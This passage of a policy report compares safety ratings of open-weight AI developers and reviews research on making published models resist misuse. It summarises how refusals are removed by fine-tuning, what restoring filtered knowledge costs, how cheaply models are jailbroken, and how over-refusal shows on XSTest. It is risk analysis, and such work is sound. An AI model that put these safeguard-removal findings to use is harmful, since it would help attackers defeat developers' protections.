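| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
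| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max preview | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

AIR-Bench is the most relevant of these to refusals. It has 5,694 prompts covering 314 kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to privacy violations, and the score is the share that a model appropriately refuses. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest score, at 40 percent, and the next lowest model scored 77 percent.

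GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, refused 94 percent, the highest share of any model in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of that caution may be excessive, because GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46 on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances being helpful with being harmless.

The averages in the HELM Safety column don't all cover the same tests. The benchmark has five tests, including BBQ, which checks for social bias. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its published average of 0.87 leaves that result out. Including it would lower the average to 0.70. Mistral's published average includes its BBQ score of 0.14. Leaving BBQ out for every model would give Mistral 0.81 and put GLM-5.1 last with 0.77.

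BBQ counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so scores that low may reflect wrongly formatted answers rather than bias. Either way, the gap between Google and Mistral on HELM Safety is much smaller than it looks. Mistral would still compare poorly after a correction, because it is also last on the other three benchmarks.

One of the CAIS tests consists of hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, so they appear to be the percentage of questions a model answered. The Mistral and DeepSeek models scored 100, the Google and Alibaba models 99.5, and the Zhipu model 98.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. If that reading is right, the first five models already answer almost all such questions, so nobody would need to remove their refusals to get answers.

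All these tests used unmodified models. Under the fine-tuning indicator in the same domain, staff note that GLM-5 has no tamper-resistant safeguards. A reviewer could reasonably give Zhipu full credit for GLM-5.1's refusals, or discount them because people can train them away. The institute's method allows either choice and doesn't show which one the reviewers made.

The benchmarks also don't cover the Google and Alibaba models that people can modify. The index rates each company's flagship model, so Google is scored on Gemini's behaviour and Alibaba on that of a closed version of Qwen. Gemma and the open Qwen models get only a sentence or two under the fine-tuning indicator. Someone choosing between Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 would learn very little from the two companies' grades.

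### Does the index penalise openness?

Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. That criticism is fair for the fine-tuning indicator, but it doesn't explain Mistral's grades.

An open-weight developer can improve its entry on the indicator only by adding tamper-resistant safeguards. The institute doesn't use the indicator to record whether a company tested a copy retrained for harm, delayed releasing the weights, or searches afterward for versions with the safeguards removed. Mistral let outsiders test Large 4 before it published the weights, but it would currently get the same entry as a company that released its weights immediately without testing.

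Raters can also favour closed models less directly, by rewarding measures that work only when the developer runs the model. The institute credits OpenAI for publishing regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use of its systems, which no developer could do for private use of downloaded weights. Marking a developer down for lacking these measures makes little sense if its model is too weak to help anyone do serious damage. Raters should instead ask whether the developer checked that the model was weak.

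Rating only flagships is also unfair to Mistral. Its best model at the time was open, so every weakness in it counted, while Google's and Alibaba's open releases hardly count because both companies keep their best models closed.

Still, the grades aren't closely related to openness. Zhipu publishes its flagship and got the same C- in Current Harms as Alibaba, which keeps its flagship closed. Zhipu also did better than Meta (D-) and xAI (F), whose latest models are closed. If reviewers had marked companies down heavily for publishing weights, Zhipu should have received a low grade, as Mistral did.

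The index treats openness as a benefit in one indicator, user privacy, which covers whether people can run a company's most powerful model on their own machines. DeepSeek and Zhipu get an unqualified "yes."

Mistral should also have received a "yes" but apparently didn't. Under the fine-tuning indicator, staff describe Large 3 as a frontier model with fully released weights. The privacy row has only eight entries for nine companies. The last, for Alibaba, reads "No, but less-powerful models are open-sourced" and seems to cover Mistral too. If it does, the institute treated Large 3 as open under fine-tuning, where openness is a risk, but as closed under privacy, where openness is an advantage. If it doesn't, Mistral has no entry. The privacy row still has a "yes" for Meta, although the fine-tuning entry describes Meta's current flagship as closed, so carelessness is a better explanation than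 bias. Correcting this would help Mistral, but only on another indicator that counts for around 2 percent of the total.

Mistral's other grades have little to do with its open weights, since a company that releases weights can still publish risk assessments and a safety framework. Mistral got an F for Risk Assessment because it had published almost nothing for reviewers to assess, and an F for Safety Frameworks because it had published no framework.

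If the reviewers had given Mistral the same C as Google for Current Harms, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.33, to about 0.66, which is close to xAI's failing score of 0.65.

The fine-tuning indicator records a real difference, and an index of safety practices should include it. A better version would distinguish between open-weight developers by what they did before release. The institute already collects some of that evidence in its Risk Assessment domain, which has an indicator for how thoroughly companies try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Testing a retrained copy would count in a developer's favour on that indicator. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral all got an F in that domain.

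The panel's outlook is another possible source of bias. Axios points out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic AI risk. This probably matters most in the existential safety domain, where reviewers judge whether companies have a credible plan for controlling extremely capable AI. Mistral's leaders play down catastrophic risk, and the institute criticises them for it. Reviewers' opinions have less influence on judgements based on benchmark scores or missing documents.

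### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind got 20 percent and NVIDIA 16 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the highest score was Anthropic's 34 percent.

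The other four developers have no score because SaferAI rates only published frameworks. A company can therefore avoid a poor rating by not publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute handles this better by grading all the companies it selects.

None of the 65 criteria is about publishing weights or about what outsiders do to a released model. Two of them come close:

- **Matching attackers' efforts:** a company should justify that its tests draw out as much ability as a likely attacker could. Google scored 50 percent and NVIDIA 0 percent.
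- **Allowing for later improvements:** a company should explain how it accounts for techniques that could make a model more capable after training. Google scored 25 percent and NVIDIA 10 percent.

For the criterion on attackers' efforts, Stelling and colleagues suggest testing a version of the model fine-tuned for the dangerous task, "to account for the case that threat actors attain weights". This is the right test for an open-weight model, but they seem to have theft in mind, as Google does, rather than deliberate release.

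SaferAI's published weightings make the imbalance clear. The share of the total score that depends on each subject is:

- **Protecting weights from theft:** 25% × 50% × 35% for security measures, plus 25% × 65% × 30% × 35% for security targets, or about 6 percent.
- **The two criteria closest to modification:** 25% × 50% × 40% × (30% + 15%), or about 2 percent.

A developer that publishes its models can still earn the points for security by promising to protect the weights until release. But the rating has no reward for a good policy on open release and no clear penalty for a bad one. Google got 75 percent for its written security targets, joint second among the 12 companies, although its framework already had the open-release clause, which lets the company set those targets aside.

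Another of SaferAI's criteria does expose a weakness in that clause. Google scored 10 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, because it refers to "severe harm" without saying what that means. Without such a definition, a company that plans to weigh the benefits of an open release against the risks can justify almost any release. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies could collectively weaken standards by measuring risk relative to their competitors, and the marginal risk argument has the same problem.

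NVIDIA scored higher than Google on risk governance, 23 percent to 11 percent, partly because it promises regular safety drills and wants engineers to consider risks in their daily work. These are good practices that could help NVIDIA notice a dangerous model, but they don't test what someone could turn Nemotron into. NVIDIA scored zero on the criterion that comes closest to requiring such a test.

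Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to the scores. The scores are based on what companies wrote, so a company that tests retrained copies but leaves this out of its framework gets no credit. They also reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it rated, though that doesn't affect Google or NVIDIA. The scores are also becoming dated, because Google has since published version 3.1 of its framework and SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

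The institute built its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI's indicators, although its own reviewers do the grading. The two raters therefore have the same gap in what they measure. When the institute next grades DeepSeek, reviewers may well give it credit for having a published policy, but no indicator in that domain specifically covers the policy's best feature, the separate approval for releasing weights.

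### METR's comparison

METR compares safety frameworks but doesn't score them. The December 2025 version of its comparison lists nine elements that safety policies have in common and records which of 12 companies include each one. Of the six developers, it again covers only Google and NVIDIA.

| Element | Google | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Yes | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes |
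| Safeguards for deployed models | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Yes | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to update the policy | Yes | Yes |

Google has all nine of METR's elements and NVIDIA has five. None of the nine concerns open release or modification by outsiders. The element on model weights is about preventing unauthorised access.

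The missing element on full abilities matters most for NVIDIA. SaferAI agrees with METR on this gap and gave NVIDIA a zero on a similar criterion. The gap will matter more once NVIDIA releases Nemotron 4.

Google's nine out of nine from METR doesn't show that its policy covers fine-tuning. METR counts an element as present if the policy includes it, so Google's promise to draw out a model's abilities counts even though it doesn't mention fine-tuning. This was a reasonable way to set up the list, because METR was describing what the policies share, and few companies had written anything about open release for it to compare.

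### What other raters measure

CFG found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. Without one, raters have little to judge developers against, and most measure related qualities such as openness, transparency or resistance to tricks.

Some raters count openness in a developer's favour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares how much companies disclose about their models. The five developers with open weights outscored the eight with closed weights overall and in every domain. Stanford CRFM adds that some prominent open-weight developers, including Alibaba, are still quite opaque. Mistral and Google got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and components.

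The European Open Source AI Index goes further and treats openness as the goal, but Mistral did poorly there too. In December 2025 the index's editors described the Mistral 3 family, which includes Large 3, as "lightweight on openness". So one rater marked Mistral down for weak safety and another for not being open enough, which makes it less likely that openness caused Mistral's low grades.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably trick four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be tricked for under $300, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood the attempts. Of the six developers in this report, only Google is on the leaderboard, with a closed model.

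This method would suit open-weight models well. A rater could estimate the cost of retraining Gemma 4 or GLM-5.3 until it reliably helps with an attack, and publish that figure next to the cost of jailbreaking a closed model. Even if the two costs were similar when tested, only the closed model's developer could then fix the problem for every user.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a newer tracker of how models behave when they act on their own found large differences between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst. These results are useful to a company that wants to run an open model as an agent, but they don't cover what people can change a model into.

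On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition of its ratings, published in July. Last year's winter edition came out in December, so a new one may follow soon. It would be the first to take account of DeepSeek's new policy and Mistral's Large 4.

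## What could a developer do about modification, and does it work?

A developer can make a published model harder to misuse, but no known method stops a capable group from retraining it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the best-supported method, though researchers have undone its effect in small models for about $80 of computing. Attempts to make refusals survive retraining have mostly failed when outsiders tested them. Staged release gives defenders some time, and licences and tracking help mainly against copies that people share publicly.

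### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Someone who removes a model's refusals gets whatever capabilities the model already has. If its training didn't cover how to make a virus spread more easily, the attacker has to train it on that.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats and searched the training text for them. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were used without further review. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed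 for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, they did no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps. That was more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the added safeguards. A company that adapts a filtered model for harmless work is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

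Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, which let them keep the useful parts of a document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the difference was only 30-fold.

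The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. Filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Their attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in rented computing.

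They also ran their own experiment, training models with up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of text and leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting virus proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and cost $47 to $79.

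Larger models cost more to restore, but probably not enough to matter. Suppose someone ran the *Deep Ignorance* attack on a filtered model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses about 49 billion weights at a time:

6 × 49 billion × 305 million ≈ 9 × 10^19 operations

That would cost roughly $300 in computing at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used. The true cost would be higher, because larger filtered models seem to need more text to recover and the attacker would need many chips at once. Even ten times that amount wouldn't deter a serious group.

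Finding the right text might be a greater obstacle. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack cost more than $200,000 to create, including its tests, and contains only fairly harmless material. Detailed instructions for a weapon would be harder to collect, but virus proteins are in public databases. The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying that, less than a month after the release of Evo, an AI model of DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

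An attacker can also give the model the missing information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this at first, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. However, someone who can already find the right passage needs the model less.

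### What filtering can't prevent

Filtering training data removes knowledge much more reliably than it changes behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models weren't consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering would do little about the abusive stories that the modified Gemma 3 wrote in the Financial Times test.

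Removing hacking knowledge from a model would also make it worse at security work and perhaps at programming. Zhipu instead trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the results may depend heavily on how a developer filters.

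They also searched the reports of ten popular model families, chosen in October 2025, for mentions of choosing training data with safety in mind. Alibaba's Qwen3 report and Google's Gemma 3 report each spend one to three sentences on it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano report has a paragraph. They found no mention in the reports for DeepSeek's R1 or Zhipu's GLM-4.5, and didn't cover Mistral. They caution that a developer may have used a method without reporting it.

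At least three of the six developers mention filtering, but it is hard to know how much they removed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they filtered or how they checked that it worked.

### Training safeguards to survive retraining

A developer can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's training, then adjusts the model so that such attacks work less well. Other methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

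The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers have attacked the safeguards, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for erasing knowledge.

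*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest comparisons, tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five Llama versions with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes tampering that ruins the model. Without it, one attack cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 59 to 18 percent.

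Harmful answers received scores from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before modification and reached 0.90 after it.

Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but larger models didn't seem to be better protected. In a more limited test, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 examples.

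TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score by more than half before any attack. Few companies would publish such a model. None of the seven defences the researchers applied themselves withstood the full attacks while keeping the model useful.

The defences did better against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of the data harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a business whose training data contains some bad material, but an attacker could train for longer.

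None of the six developers is known to use tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in any of the reports they checked, which fits the Future of Life Institute's findings. Developers have good reason not to rely on the current methods, given the test results.

### Testing a modified version before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can retrain a copy to be harmful and measure how much it then helps with harmful tasks. A reassuring result can justify publishing the model, though the test doesn't make it safer. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Google has said it ran such a test on the first Gemma, and Zhipu apparently ran a narrower one, but neither has published detailed results.

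### Does releasing a model in stages help?

In a staged release, a developer offers a model to a few trusted users, then through an API, and publishes the weights last. Until that last step, it can still decide not to publish them.

In August 2026, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, and gave selected security partners access in a controlled setting. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay open weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Zhipu also announced that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The best argument for a delay is probably that it gives maintainers of such software a head start.

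But two weeks is a short time to fix that many flaws and install the fixes everywhere. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

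Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Zhipu, present the GLM-5.3 release as a good example of a staged approach. But their own framework sets a stricter test, recommending full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants" as well as for the original. A delay helps a developer meet that test only if the developer uses the time to test such variants and is willing to cancel the release.

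A developer could learn more from the waiting period by offering hosted fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer might leave the training data unrestricted at this stage, since filters would hide the kinds of misuse it wants to discover. The developer would need to supervise this closely, but it would still hold the weights.

Mistral also delayed releasing the weights of Large 4, and DeepSeek's December policy requires separate approval for releasing weights. Google and Alibaba go further by keeping their strongest models closed, which is the surest protection for those models.

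Researchers have also proposed ways to share a model without fully giving it away. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and constant communication with those servers slows the model down. The developer could also encrypt the model so that users can run it only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues say this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while the largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion.

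### What licences and tracking can do

Licence terms give a developer grounds to complain about a modified copy, but they rarely stop anyone. CFG cites Meta's Llama models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. Google and NVIDIA dropped their relevant restrictions in April 2026, and the most common licences for the other developers' open models don't prohibit safeguard removal.

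A developer needs to recognise its model before it can enforce any terms. To do this, it can hide a watermark in the weights, for example by training the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt. Casper and colleagues report that many watermarks become undetectable after people fine-tune, merge or compress a model.

Another approach compares the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Checking one suspicious upload takes little compute, but mapping every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. These methods also work poorly on models made by merging several others.

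Even imperfect tracking would let hosting sites remove the most dangerous copies before many people found them. A site may still reasonably keep an unrestricted model that researchers use.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracking methods in the reports on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Nemotron Nano or GLM-4.5. Google does count public Gemma variants, but it hasn't said that it looks for ones with their safeguards removed.

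### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the date and the skill that researchers measure.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
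| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

CFG reports the Epoch AI estimate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the general estimate for December 2025, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives both hacking estimates. DeepSeek gives a similar estimate of its own lag, three to six months.

On the hardest tasks, the gap can be much wider than the estimates suggest. AISI and its American counterpart tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but did much worse than the leading American models. It also helped with the attacks without refusing, so nobody would have had to remove its safeguards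 first.

GLM-5.3's ranking against other models depended on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, it scored 84.5 percent and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored below both.

### Does one more release add much risk?

People who favour release rely on the marginal risk argument that withholding a model achieves little if a comparable one is already free. In *Public Safety*, NTIA said that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did. It also said that hackers already had free tools and might not switch. That was a reasonable judgement in 2024, but models have improved a great deal since.

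Critics can accept this argument for any single release and still object to it as a general rule. If every developer reasons this way, the freely available level keeps rising, and nobody decides whether the total increase is acceptable. Tse and colleagues, who include Zhipu staff, agree that small increases can compound.

CFG notes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Because nobody can recall the weights, a model released by mistake remains a point of comparison for every later release.

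The effect of withholding a model depends largely on what other developers would release. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting gains only a few weeks. But few companies can build the strongest open models, so one company's decision can change what is freely available for months.

How much a delay of a few months helps also depends on the danger. Security teams can use the time to find and fix software flaws, which is why AISI warns that a shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The same delay might help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to develop than software fixes.

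Comparing models' abilities can also miss some of the risk. NTIA noted that people can experiment freely on an open model and then use what they learn against closed ones. One technique developed on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A weaker open model could therefore make stronger closed models less safe, even if nobody used it directly in an attack.

Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, as well as with today's free models, would show how far the abilities of freely available models have risen overall. A large rise would show that developers or governments need to agree on a common limit. It wouldn't always justify one developer withholding a model, since that can't undo earlier releases. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend regularly reviewing whether the cumulative rise in abilities should change the threshold for release.
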